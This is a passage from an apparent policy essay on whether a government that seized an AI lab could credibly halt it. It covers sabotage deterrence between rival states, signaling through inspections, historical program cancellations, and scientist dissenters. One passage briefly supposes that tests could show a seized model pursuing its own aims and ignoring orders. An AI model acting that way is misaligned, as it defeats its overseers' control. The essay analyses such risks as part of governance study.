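The best-known proposal for managing this rivalry relies on the threat of sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it, so any state that tried should expect others to disable the project before it was finished. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists.

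A state would start by spying to learn what the rival was building. It could then use hackers or recruited insiders to spoil a training run without revealing itself, as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on a data center's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come later, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think defenders would struggle to prevent all this, since a large underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff.

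*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that a "Manhattan Project" in the desert would be visible to satellites and would provoke an attack, which would make it dangerous for a government to seize a lab in order to race. The paper also dismisses voluntary moratoriums, because armed forces want the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid. Its proposal could nevertheless help a government that really wants to stop. If China could probably wreck a restarted American project, the United States would gain less by restarting. If the United States could do the same to a Chinese project, it would not need to keep its own project running to avoid domination, so r, the added risk from stopping, would fall.

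That works only if sabotage is effective, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that better defenses could make covert sabotage impossible and leave only the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable between nuclear powers. A takeover would push in that direction, because soldiers, security clearances and isolated networks would block covert sabotage first, while the buildings would remain just as easy to hit from the air.

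Sabotage is also hard to trace. Mueller observes in the Kreps and colleagues collection that a state cannot credibly threaten to punish an attack if it does not know who was responsible. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see this ambiguity as an advantage, because training runs are unpredictable even without interference and a failure need not cause a diplomatic crisis. But the same unpredictability could lead engineers to mistake an ordinary failure for an attack, and their government could then retaliate against an innocent country.

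The most serious difficulty for a halted project is that a rival might attack it by mistake, because a guarded lab that has stopped looks much like one that is racing. If China damaged a lab that was only doing safety research, it would slow the work of making AI controllable, and it might persuade the Americans that their restraint had gained them nothing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want inspections to reduce this danger, and suggest that the threat of sabotage would give each side the leverage to demand them. They also imagine AI inspectors that could examine a site's code and report only whether it was breaking the rules, though they admit this is speculative. Each side would also need to trust the inspector.

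### What would make a halt believable?

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make their intentions credible. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at once, such as mobilizing troops, or tie their hands, usually with a public promise that would hurt them politically to break. Fearon was mainly concerned with how a state shows that it will fight. Patell and Guest ask how a state that might soon dominate its rivals through AI could show that it will leave them alone. They find that sunk costs are nearly useless for this, because a state with bad intentions would gladly incur them too.

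An invented example shows why. Suppose calming China is worth 10 to an American government that has really stopped, and 40 to one that is cheating, because an alarmed China might also wreck a secret project worth 30. If a gesture reduces either government's payoff by 8, the honest one still gains 2 and the cheating one gains 32. Both would make the gesture, so China could not use it to tell them apart. Now suppose the gesture is to admit inspectors, who have a chance p of exposing the secret project, and that exposure would wipe out the cheating government's gain of 40. Its expected payoff is then 40(1 − p) − 8, which is negative if p is more than 0.8, so only an honest government would invite the inspectors. If the secret project were worth 300 instead of 30, the inspectors would need a better than 97 percent chance of finding it to deter a cheating government from inviting them.

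Patell and Guest call this growth in the temptation to cheat the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem: a later government, or the same one with more power, may not share the intentions of the government that made the promise. A promise to halt is easier to make credible than a promise to be kind with a superior weapon, since inspectors can check chips today but not future intentions. But both problems return if the government keeps the weights and could resume development.

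The steps below would each tell a rival something about a seized project.

| Step | What it would suggest | What it would cost the state | How a cheat could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the lab's chips idle and open them to inspection | The seized lab is not training new models | Billions of dollars of unused equipment, and some secrets about hardware and security | Train on chips elsewhere |
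| Publish the orders that stop the work | Officials have tied themselves to a halt | Lawsuits, and embarrassment if the government changes course | Issue a classified order that permits the work |
| Release the staff | The people a secret project would need are elsewhere | Knowledge of the lab's methods spreads to competitors, possibly foreign ones | Keep a small core team, or let AI do the research |
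| Notify the rival in advance | The government is not trying to gain from surprise | Time for thieves, lawsuits and employees who want to copy the weights | Give notice and go ahead anyway |
| Publish the evidence of danger | The government had a real reason to stop | Clues that could help others build the same model | Exaggerate the danger |

Idle chips would be the most convincing evidence of a halt, because leaving them unused would set back a state that wanted to race. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, lists accounting for the use of AI chips in data centers among the costly signals open to governments. Patell and Guest argue that a rival must be satisfied both about the AI systems it knows of and that no others exist. Inspecting one lab's chips could not settle the second point, because any one lab has only a fraction of the world's AI compute. The government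 would also have to open other labs and the big cloud companies to inspection, and they would object.

Rival states would have less reason to share Flerov's suspicion if they could see the lab's former researchers publishing, speaking at conferences and taking ordinary jobs. This evidence will weaken as AI takes over more of the research, because a secret project could then more easily proceed without these people. Classification would also limit it, because researchers who know state secrets cannot speak freely about why the lab closed.

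A published order is the easiest step and the weakest. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, particularly if the United States gained by it. A statute would constrain the government more, as long as courts and legislators could find out when officials broke it.

Unlike the other steps, publishing the evidence of danger would work by changing what Chinese officials thought of their own project. If the evidence raised their estimate of c, the chance of losing control, they might slow down even if they doubted that the United States had halted. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing safety research partly to signal a wish to cooperate. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because it was safer if both countries had them.

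None of these steps has to remove all doubt. Suppose Chinese officials initially see a 25 percent chance that the halt is real. News of guards outside the data centers should not change that estimate, because they would expect guards whether the halt was real or a sham. Suppose inspectors then find the chips idle, and that this is nine times as likely after a real halt as after a sham. The officials' estimate should then rise to 75 percent. In the version of the trust dilemma where mutual restraint is worth only 3, a state does better to stop once it puts the chance that its rival has stopped above 50 percent, so the inspection would be enough to change China's decision.

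A president can use a hotline on the first day of a seizure, but inspectors need an agreement, access and equipment, so Beijing might choose its response before they arrive. Washington could negotiate inspections beforehand as part of a general agreement on data centers, without revealing a plan to seize any particular lab.

A government could also put something valuable at stake. Patell and Guest discuss escrow, in which the United States would hand over assets and get them back only if it kept its word. Escrow would not depend on voters or on the opinion of other countries. But the assets would have to be worth more than a secret lead in AI, and no government has tried escrow on that scale.

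## When have governments cancelled their own large technology programs?

Governments have cancelled their own large technology programs, sometimes while a rival continued the same work. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program without waiting for the Soviet Union to end its own. The Army had usable weapons and a factory to make more. The United States has never rebuilt that arsenal. Of the six cancellations described here, this one comes closest to the halt that supporters of a takeover want.

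### A weapon the government thought it could do without

The U.S. biological weapons program began in 1942, when Secretary of War Henry Stimson told President Roosevelt that germ warfare was "dirty business" but that the country had to be prepared for it. The program was still growing two decades later, according to an internal history written in 1977 and released by the U.S. Army (2009). In 1962 the Army got $20.1 million to enlarge its plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, which made six agents between 1964 and 1967. By the end of 1964 the Air Force had as much wheat rust, a crop disease, as it had asked for. Then the Vietnam War took priority, and Army spending on the program fell from $38 million in fiscal year 1966 to $31 million in 1969.

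The war also made the program unpopular. American forces were spraying herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial. In April 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, who expected more criticism, asked the White House for a full review of chemical and biological weapons. That summer the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to cut $16 million for offensive work on both kinds of weapon.

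In October, National Security Council staff summarized the review and found that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Nobody could confine their effects to a target or predict them well. Infection takes time to spread, so retaliation would come late, and in an all-out nuclear war the weapons would probably add nothing. The staff set out four options, from a full arsenal to purely defensive research. Laird's office recommended defensive research only, and every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed.

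The question was nearly settled when the council met on November 18, so it talked mostly about chemical weapons, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Nixon announced his decision a week later. His advisers thought the added risk from stopping (r in the rule for continuing or stopping) was close to zero, because American nuclear weapons would deter a Soviet attack whether or not the United States had biological weapons.

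The same review covered chemical weapons, but Nixon did not give them up. The United States had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents, and officials generally agreed that Soviet chemical forces in Europe were stronger. Supporters of the stockpile argued that a threat to reply in kind would deter a gas attack and force Soviet troops to fight in clumsy protective suits too. Opponents answered that nuclear weapons could also deter gas attacks. Nixon promised not to use lethal gas first but kept the stockpile, and the United States resumed production in 1987. Officials could call both biological and chemical weapons redundant, but they acted on that argument only for biological weapons, which the military had no convincing use for.

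The United States also had a reason to want biological weapons eliminated everywhere. Almost any industrial country could make them. Okutani (2007), in *Structuring Biodefense*, notes that the 1969 review identified their spread as a threat to the United States. The country already had a large nuclear arsenal, so it had little to gain from a cheap weapon that could help weaker states catch up.

The decision was also good politics. Wampler (2001) recounts in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* that Nixon had his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved it. A president can evidently win credit for stopping a program, at least when voters already dislike it.

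### How the decision lasted

Officials first had to decide whether the ban on biological weapons covered toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Toxins could count as either chemical or biological weapons, and the Army thought one that causes severe food poisoning was especially promising. Nixon extended the ban to toxins in February 1970. A halt to AI development could lead to similar disputes, for example over whether improving an existing model counts as training a more capable one.

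Between May 1971 and May 1972, the Army destroyed the germ weapons it had made for use against people. It had destroyed its stocks of crop diseases by February 1973. Independent observers checked the work in both cases. Pine Bluff became a toxicology center. Fort Detrick in Maryland, the main laboratory, turned largely to cancer research, and Nixon told an audience there that the laboratory would now help the local community and perhaps the world. Finding new work for the laboratories made the decision easier for local people to accept.

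The destruction was not complete. According to Wampler, the CIA violated the president's order by keeping a small stockpile, including 100 grams of anthrax, and the public learned of it only through a Senate investigation in 1975.

The halt continued even after officials gave up the belief behind it, that biological weapons had little military value. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own program, and in 1986 a Pentagon official, Douglas Feith, told Congress that nobody could still hold that view. Adjusted for inflation, American spending on biological defense rose above what the offensive program had cost in most years. But the United States did not resume making the weapons. In 1975 it had ratified the treaty banning them, and it would have had to rebuild its production from almost nothing.

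Biological weapons also go bad. The military had to replace its stocks regularly, including 16 tons of wheat rust a year at a cost of $800,000, and it had already stopped doing so while the review was under way. Much of the arsenal would have spoiled if officials had done nothing more. Model weights, by contrast, don't decay, and a copy costs almost nothing to keep.

### Could leaders think the same of advanced AI?

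A president might reason that nuclear weapons already protect the United States from China, so the country could survive coming second in AI. Fearon doubts that AGI could destroy a nuclear arsenal, which supports this view. A president who accepted it would think r was low, and might be willing to stop alone.

But biological weapons had few uses besides killing people, animals and crops. AI models write software, find flaws in computer networks and earn billions of dollars. In 2026 the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos even while the Pentagon was trying to cut ties with the company. A president who had read that year's intelligence reports would be very unlikely to decide that AI in general added little to national power.

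A president could more plausibly decide that the next model would add little to the current ones, which the government could keep using after a halt. That would be reasonable if the current models already did most of what agencies needed. However, agencies and companies have kept finding uses for more capable models.

The military would probably be most likely to reach a similar judgment about AI if it doubted that it could control the system. According to the U.S. Army history, the military rejected biological weapons mainly because of "a lack of assured control." A general has little use for a weapon that may spread to his own side, or for an AI system that may ignore his orders. If tests repeatedly showed that a seized model pursued its own aims, the armed forces might not want it, and they would then agree with the people who feared the project.

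In 1969, though, officials had 27 years of research behind them, and the agencies disagreed about almost nothing. AI researchers have no such agreement, and a project's engineers could say they needed only another year to fix the problem. The Army's historians similarly suggested in 1977 that genetic engineering might one day make germs controllable. Leaders who stop a program because the technology is uncontrollable may restart it as soon as someone persuades them that it can be controlled.

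### The aircraft that officials kept half-cancelling

The nuclear-powered aircraft program was much bigger than the germ weapons program and much less successful. The Air Force wanted a bomber that could stay in the air for days without refueling. The GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the government had spent about $1.04 billion on the idea between 1946 and 1961 without building even a prototype. A reactor did run two jet engines without chemical fuel in ground tests that ended in January 1961. But Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, had concluded in July 1959 that an aircraft that could "just barely fly" was at least four years away.

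Officials had cut the program back several times before it ended. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson cancelled a planned test flight in 1953, according to AFMC Command News. The Air Force dropped a planned nuclear-powered bomber in 1956, and plans for another that would launch missiles ended in 1959. Engine research continued each time, and by November 1960 the Air Force had a new objective for a test aircraft. These partial halts therefore gave supporters time to find another reason for the project.

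Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted the nuclear-powered aircraft to fly. In 1959 it called spending $150 million a year on the program a "completely indefensible" way to put off hard decisions, but it called for a firm flight date. That July it held its first public hearings on the program, after eleven years of discussing it behind closed doors. Fear of Soviet competition had also helped the program. In December 1958 the trade press wrongly reported that the Soviet Union was already test-flying a nuclear-powered bomber.

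President Kennedy ended the program in March 1961, two months after taking office. He told Congress that the prospect of a militarily useful aircraft was still very remote, and that reaching a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. Ordinary bombers, long-range missiles and missile submarines could do the aircraft's job. More than 7,000 people were working on the program for contractors, and Time's *Grounded by the Budget* reported "howls of consternation" from manufacturers. The government kept about $20 million of related research on reactors and heat-resistant materials for the following year. It was also left with about $17 million worth of facilities that it had hardly used or had never used for their intended purpose.

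### Programs that Congress stopped paying for

Congress cancelled the American supersonic airliner program in March 1971 against the president's wishes. Britain and France were developing Concorde, and Aviation Week (1963) reported that foreign competition was speeding up the American work. Boeing won the contract to build two prototypes. The government had spent close to $1 billion on the program when the House voted 215–204 and the Senate 51–46 to end its funding. Opponents objected to the cost, the sonic booms and possible damage to the upper atmosphere.

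Concorde and a Soviet supersonic airliner were already flying by then, so the United States was behind when Congress gave up the race. The country lost little, because airlines could buy large, cheaper subsonic jets. Only 14 Concordes ever entered airline service.

The House changed its mind that May and voted to revive the airliner. But Boeing had been breaking up its team for two months, which made the cancellation much harder to reverse. Its chairman said that starting again would cost at least another $500 million, and the Senate refused.

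The Safeguard missile defense system was meant to protect American missiles from a Soviet attack. According to National Security Council minutes (1969), Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard saw no "simple rationale or basis for going ahead" at a meeting in March 1969. Nixon announced the system nine days later. Scientists campaigned against it, but it survived a Senate challenge that August by one vote.

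The Army finished one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, and the whole program cost about $6 billion. On October 2, 1975, a day after the site became fully operational, the House voted to close it. The Senate agreed, and the Army began shutting it down the following February. Members objected that Soviet missiles with several warheads each could overwhelm the site, which a 1972 treaty with Moscow limited to 100 interceptors. The treaty also limited the Soviet system around Moscow, so the United States could close Safeguard without fearing a much larger Soviet one. The United States also still had its nuclear missiles to deter an attack.

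Missile defense survived as a goal after Congress closed the Safeguard site. Research continued, and the American military still uses the powerful radar that Safeguard left behind. President Reagan began a far more ambitious program in 1983. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and put interceptors in Alaska two years later.

The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator that would have run through an 87-kilometer tunnel in Texas. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion in 1993. Congress cancelled it that October, although President Clinton wanted to continue. By then the government had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometers of tunnel. Opponents pointed to the federal deficit, the rising cost and poor management. Physicists could still use existing accelerators, and CERN, the European laboratory near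 Geneva, was planning a less powerful competitor, which the United States later helped pay for.

### South Africa's secret reversal

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and was working on a seventh. Its government said the program cost less than 800 million rand. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered the bombs destroyed early in 1990. By mid-1991 engineers had taken them apart, and the country had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. De Klerk did not tell the public about the program until March 1993.

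President F. W. de Klerk said South Africa gave up its nuclear bombs because the threat had faded. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the bombs had become an obstacle to better relations with other countries. Many observers suspect that white leaders also did not want a future black-led government to inherit the bombs. The state destroyed most of the design documents but kept the highly enriched uranium. International inspectors later checked production records against the remaining material and found them consistent with the government's account.

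A secret project can end without public pressure if the leader who controls it wants to end it, as South Africa's nuclear weapons program did. But South Africa had no nuclear-armed rival in the region, and de Klerk stood to gain from disarming because he was trying to end the country's isolation.

### What the cancelled programs had in common

| Program | Was a rival still at work? | Was there a substitute? | Had it delivered? | Did outsiders control the money? | Were its failings public? |
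|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear aircraft | Yes, but less advanced than Americans had feared | Yes: ordinary bombers and missiles | No | Yes: Congress, where a key committee wanted to continue | Partly, from 1959 |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes: nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes: Congress, which had begun to cut | Partly |
| Supersonic airliner | Yes, and ahead | Yes: subsonic jets | No | Yes: Congress ended it | Yes |
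| Safeguard | Yes, within treaty limits | Yes: the threat of nuclear retaliation | Yes, for a few months | Yes: Congress ended it | Yes |
| Super Collider | Yes, with a smaller machine | Partly: other accelerators | No | Yes: Congress ended it | Yes |
| South Africa's bombs | No | Partly: peace agreements reduced the need | Yes | No | No |

A rival was still at work in five of the six cases, so having a rival is not enough to keep a program going. The country's potential loss if the rival succeeded mattered more. American leaders could accept a French airliner or a European accelerator. They thought they could also accept Soviet germ weapons, though that was a more dangerous risk to take.

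Three of the programs had delivered what their builders promised, so a program did not have to fail to be cancelled either. In every case, though, the government had another way to meet most of the need, or thought the need had shrunk.

These six cases cannot show how often governments stop large programs, because this section includes only programs that a government stopped. Six cancellations would be half of 12 comparable programs, but only 5 percent of 120. Estimating the rate would require a list of every program above a certain size, including those that nobody remembers as controversial because they continued.

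### Why programs survive their critics

In 1977, President Carter tried to cancel the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee, which would have made more nuclear fuel than it used. He feared that its plutonium could help other countries build bombs. Congress kept funding the project while cost estimates rose into the billions and demand for such reactors disappeared. It ended the project only in 1983, after the government had spent about $1.7 billion.

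The economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll studied Clinch River and five other federal programs in *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991). They found that programs become harder to stop once large construction contracts begin. Research money is usually spread thinly, but a building project gives particular companies and districts a lot to lose. The House showed this in June 1993, when it saved the space station by 216 votes to 215 and then voted 280–150 against the Super Collider the next day. The station had contractors in many states and foreign partners. The collider had lost many supporters in 1988, when the government chose Texas over the other states that had hoped to host it.

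Local spending is only part of the explanation. The political scientist James Lindsay found in 1990 that members' general views on defense predicted their votes on nuclear weapons programs better than the money their districts received. Kennedy also ended the nuclear aircraft program even though it supported thousands of jobs. Local spending probably matters most when a vote is close and members have no strong opinion about the technology.

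Psychologists have studied a different cause, escalation of commitment, which is the tendency to put more into a failing choice to justify having made it. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw asked 240 business students to divide a fictional company's research money between two divisions. Some had chosen which division to back in an earlier round, while others were told that somebody else had chosen. When the chosen division did badly, students who had picked it themselves gave it an average of about $13 million of the next $20 million. The other groups gave about $9 million. Later studies have not always found so strong an effect, and an experiment on students with imaginary money is weak evidence of how a cabinet would behave.

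Still, the cancellations fit the pattern. Kennedy, Nixon and de Klerk each ended a program he had inherited, within about a year of taking office, so none of them had to admit a mistake of his own. Congress voted to end the other three programs, and its members could blame the people running them.

### What would carry over to a seized AI project

Officials who seized a lab to stop it would have the same advantage as Kennedy. They would not have started the project, and could blame its dangers on the company. This advantage would fade if they kept the lab running for a while, because they would then have approved its training runs and defended its budget.

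Congress could also refuse to fund the project, as it did with the airliner and the collider. But neither of those programs earned money from customers, whereas a state AI project that sold access to its existing models might earn enough to pay for training new ones. Federal law normally requires agencies to hand such income to the Treasury, so Congress would keep control of the project's funding unless it granted an exception, which the project's supporters would have reason to request.

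Existing AI models would partly substitute for more capable ones, much as ordinary bombers did for the nuclear aircraft. The comparison is weaker if China keeps developing better models. An ordinary bomber could still do its job if the Soviet Union built a nuclear-powered one, but an old model might be of little use against attackers with a much better one. An agreement that limited both the United States and China, as the 1972 treaty did for missile defense with the Soviet Union, would make the old models a better substitute.

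Several of these programs were easy to cancel because they had produced so little. When Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft, it had not flown after 15 years of work. A seized AI project would not have this weakness, because officials would have taken over the lab for having too capable a model, and its managers could show impressive results every month. If the work was classified, the public would hear little about its failures. The 1969 review of biological weapons led to a cancellation even though it was largely secret, but the defense secretary had asked for it himself, and agencies with no stake in the weapons took part. If the agency running an AI project reviewed it, the review would be much less likely to recommend a halt.

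Even a successful cancellation might not last. President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977 but let test flights of the four prototypes continue. The manufacturer kept its supporters in Congress and part of its team, and in 1981 President Reagan ordered 100 of a revised version. By contrast, when the House tried to revive the supersonic airliner, there was no flying prototype and the team was already leaving. A halted AI lab that kept its weights and researchers would be easier to revive, like the B-1.

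## Can scientists inside a state program slow it down?

When the House tried to revive the American supersonic airliner in 1971, one obstacle was that Boeing had already begun to break up its team. Scientists who thought a state AI project was dangerous might try to create that obstacle on purpose. They could do four things, and each would delay the project only under certain conditions:

- Leave. The program must need the person who goes and be unable to find someone with the same skill soon.
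- Petition. The petition must reach someone who can change the decision while it is still open, and it must persuade them.
- Refuse in advance. Most of the people who could do the work must refuse, and go on refusing when the government offers money.
- Quietly work slowly. The slow workers must control a step that everyone else is waiting for, and their managers must be unable to tell reluctance from difficulty.

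### The Manhattan Project's dissenters

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, had joined the project to deter a German bomb. Late in 1944, when it was clear that Germany had given up on building one, he asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. There is no sign that his departure delayed the bomb, which the United States tested less than seven months later.

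Rotblat might have had more effect if others had followed him, but the Army kept his reasons quiet. He recalled in *Rotblat Account* that the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier that made him out to be a Soviet spy. He could disprove it using the dates it contained, but he still had to agree not to tell anyone why he was leaving. The cover story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He later said the most common reason colleagues with similar doubts had stayed was that they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. He said others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan or feared for their careers. He thought most scientists on the project had no moral scruples about it.

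Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory signed the Franck Report of June 1945, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). They warned that other countries might have atomic bombs within ten years and wanted the United States to demonstrate the weapon in an uninhabited place before using it. James Franck, who led the group, took the report to Washington on June 12. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts that an aide falsely told him Secretary of War Stimson was out of town, so Franck left the report with an assistant. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, attached a note criticizing it.

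Stimson may never have read the report, and the Carnegie Endowment (2005) finds it unclear how much the administration discussed it. Four physicists who advised Stimson's committee, including Compton, Lawrence and Oppenheimer, did consider a demonstration that month and rejected it. They wrote in the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political and military problems of atomic power. Officials who wanted to ignore the Chicago group could therefore cite more eminent scientists.

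Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed the final version of a petition to Truman on July 17, 1945, the day after the first atomic bomb test. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked him not to use the bomb on Japan unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* (Gest) counts about 152 signers of three versions, based on archival research by Howard Gest, who had signed at Oak Ridge.

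The signers made up about 0.1 percent of the project's peak workforce, but most workers did not know they were making a bomb and so could not object to it. The Army also stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge, on the grounds that it hinted that a bomb was ready. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of collecting signatures, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

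Szilard agreed to send the petition through official channels. He gave it to Compton on July 19, Compton gave it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, and Nichols sent it to General Groves. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's on August 1, five days before the United States bombed Hiroshima. Stimson's assistant put it in a secret file, and Truman never saw it. The War Department explained in a 1946 memorandum that the proper authorities had already settled the question.

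A quicker route might not have helped. Ralph Bard, the Navy's under secretary, sat on Stimson's committee and dissented from its advice to use the bomb without warning. According to one account that Gest cites, Bard even argued with Truman in person, without success. And neither the Franck Report nor Szilard's petition asked the government to stop building bombs.

Szilard failed when he asked the government to hold back in 1945, but he had been far more successful in 1939, when he was offering it a weapon and drafted the letter that Einstein sent to Roosevelt. Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, reviews a study of Szilard's failure which argues that only decision-makers can reliably affect decisions. Langosco accepts only the weaker claim that people who want influence need to understand how their institution works. Bard's failure suggests that even this understanding may not be enough.

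The signers faced consequences for their protest. Postwar Army lists marked each Chicago signer as "Important" or "Not Important", and few signers continued in weapons work. Some could not get a clearance, while others no longer wanted to do the work. Groves also kept the petition secret after the war. One of his officers guessed that he feared readers would think dissent had slowed the project, though there is no evidence that it had.

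### A dissenter with access to the leader

Andrei Sakharov had the access that Szilard lacked. He was a principal designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and by 1958 he had come to believe that radiation from each megaton tested in the atmosphere would eventually kill about 10,000 people. That year he persuaded Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific director, to ask Nikita Khrushchev to call off a series of tests, but Khrushchev refused. In July 1961 Sakharov passed Khrushchev a note opposing new tests, and Khrushchev scolded him in front of other officials and scientists for meddling in politics. In October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history, which Sakharov had helped design.

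In 1962 Sakharov again failed to stop a test, which he thought duplicated another. According to his memoirs, he had more success that year when he suggested to his minister that the Soviet Union accept a ban on all tests except underground ones. The Soviet Union signed such a treaty in 1963. Diplomats had been discussing the idea for several years, so how much he contributed is uncertain, and the Soviet Union and the United States went on testing underground. The authorities removed him from secret work in 1968, after an essay of his appeared abroad, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing.

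### Refusals from outside the program

On April 12, 1957, eighteen leading West German physicists and chemists declared that none of them would help make, test or use nuclear weapons. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer wanted to arm the new West German army with tactical nuclear weapons, which he described as a development of artillery. The Spectator (1957) reported that many West Germans admired the scientists.

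West Germany never built a bomb, but the signers' refusal to work on one was probably not the reason. Adenauer had already promised in 1954 not to manufacture atomic weapons, a step the British foreign secretary called voluntary in UK Parliament's *weapons manufacture*. The signers could withhold their labor from a German bomb, but Adenauer did not need German physicists to get American nuclear weapons. The signers could not keep nuclear weapons from being stationed in the country, as Kuoppamäki (2007) notes in *50 Years of Anti-Nuke*.

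American physicists tried a much larger refusal in the 1980s, when President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to develop defenses against nuclear missiles, was recruiting university researchers. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had pledged not to work on it, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI*. The magazine OPN reported that 57 percent of professors in the top 20 departments signed. In Britain, 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments that organizers reached signed a similar pledge, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*.

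The program could manage without most of the signers. One of its officials said that very little of its work was basic research, and that only a small share of engineers had signed the pledge. Staff at government and industrial laboratories rarely controlled where their money came from, so for some of them the pledge would have meant promising to resign. They circulated a letter to Congress instead. Meanwhile, researchers interested in SDI money had sent in about 3,000 inquiries.

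The pledge was also an attempt to influence Congress. Its text, which the American Physical Society (APS) reproduces, warned that well-known universities would lend the program legitimacy just as it was seeking congressional support. Congress gave SDI less than Reagan requested, but it was also considering budget deficits and arms treaties, and nobody has isolated the pledge's effect. Many physicists wanted to limit the program without ending it. In a 1986 survey, physicists opposed deploying the system by 62 percent to 23 but favored basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21. Some AI researchers may similarly oppose certain uses of a model but still want to study it.

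### Did Heisenberg hold back the German bomb?

Werner Heisenberg was the leading theorist in Germany's wartime uranium project, and some people believe he deliberately kept Hitler from getting a bomb. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Kant, 2002) describes two extreme accounts of him. Thomas Powers portrayed him in a 1993 book as almost a resistance fighter, while Paul Rose portrayed him in 1998 as a liar who did not understand how a bomb worked.

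Much of the evidence comes from Farm Hall, an English country house where the British held ten German scientists in 1945 and secretly recorded them. Heisenberg laughed when one of the others wondered about microphones, so he probably spoke freely. On August 6, after the news of Hiroshima, he told the chemist Otto Hahn that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235, many times too much. About a week later he gave the others a far better estimate in a lecture. If he had known the right figure during the war and hidden it from the Nazis, he would have had little reason to mislead Hahn in private. Powers takes the quick correction as a sign that Heisenberg had understood the problem all along, but an excellent physicist who now knew that a bomb was possible could also have worked it out in a week.

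The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said at Farm Hall that the German scientists had failed to build an atomic bomb because they had not wanted to succeed. Hahn did not believe him. Max von Laue, who was detained with them but had not worked on the project, wrote in 1959 that this explanation developed in conversations at meals. Weizsäcker led those conversations while Heisenberg was mostly silent, and Laue heard no ethical argument.

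Kant thinks Heisenberg and Weizsäcker cared less about a bomb than some colleagues, mainly because technical and military problems bored them. Only Hahn seems to have had serious scruples. Heisenberg went back to particle physics during the war, and Weizsäcker published a book of philosophy. The project had only 70 to 100 scientists, in scattered groups that often disliked each other, and some of its leaders used it to keep young physicists away from the front. All this could explain why the work was slow, even if nobody sabotaged it.

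The German scientists had more effect through their advice. Early in 1942 they told the army that a bomb was possible but would take years, and the army gave up control of the project. At Farm Hall, Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the moral courage to recommend employing 120,000 men on it. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush gave Roosevelt a more hopeful forecast. Both governments had to rely on experts to say how long a bomb would take, and neither had yet spent much money. A scientist who wants to slow a program may therefore have the most influence by giving a discouraging forecast before the program is large. But a dishonest forecast would be dangerous, because officials who caught one scientist lying might ignore the next honest warning.

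### When a refusal causes delay

Suppose a project's most difficult work would take the 40 people who can do it another 12 months, and ten of them leave. If nobody can replace them, the other 30 need 16 months, a delay of four months. If the project can hire equally good people after six months, the delay shrinks to six weeks. If the 40 had only five weeks of work left, losing ten of them for good would delay the project by less than two weeks.

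The example is invented, and it assumes that everyone contributes equally and that those who stay work no harder. It still helps explain the historical cases. Rotblat was one of many physicists, and he left when most of the hard problems were nearly solved. The West German government could turn to an ally for weapons. SDI mostly needed engineers, and few of them had signed the boycott pledge. Refusals would have threatened the American bomb more in 1940, when only a few dozen physicists understood the problem, but most of them feared Germany and wanted the government to move faster.

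Departures can also make a project less careful. People who leave because of a danger are usually the ones who would have warned about it, and managers may replace them with people who worry less. An objector who stays, as Sakharov did for years, can keep arguing but also keeps contributing to the project.

### What AI staff have done

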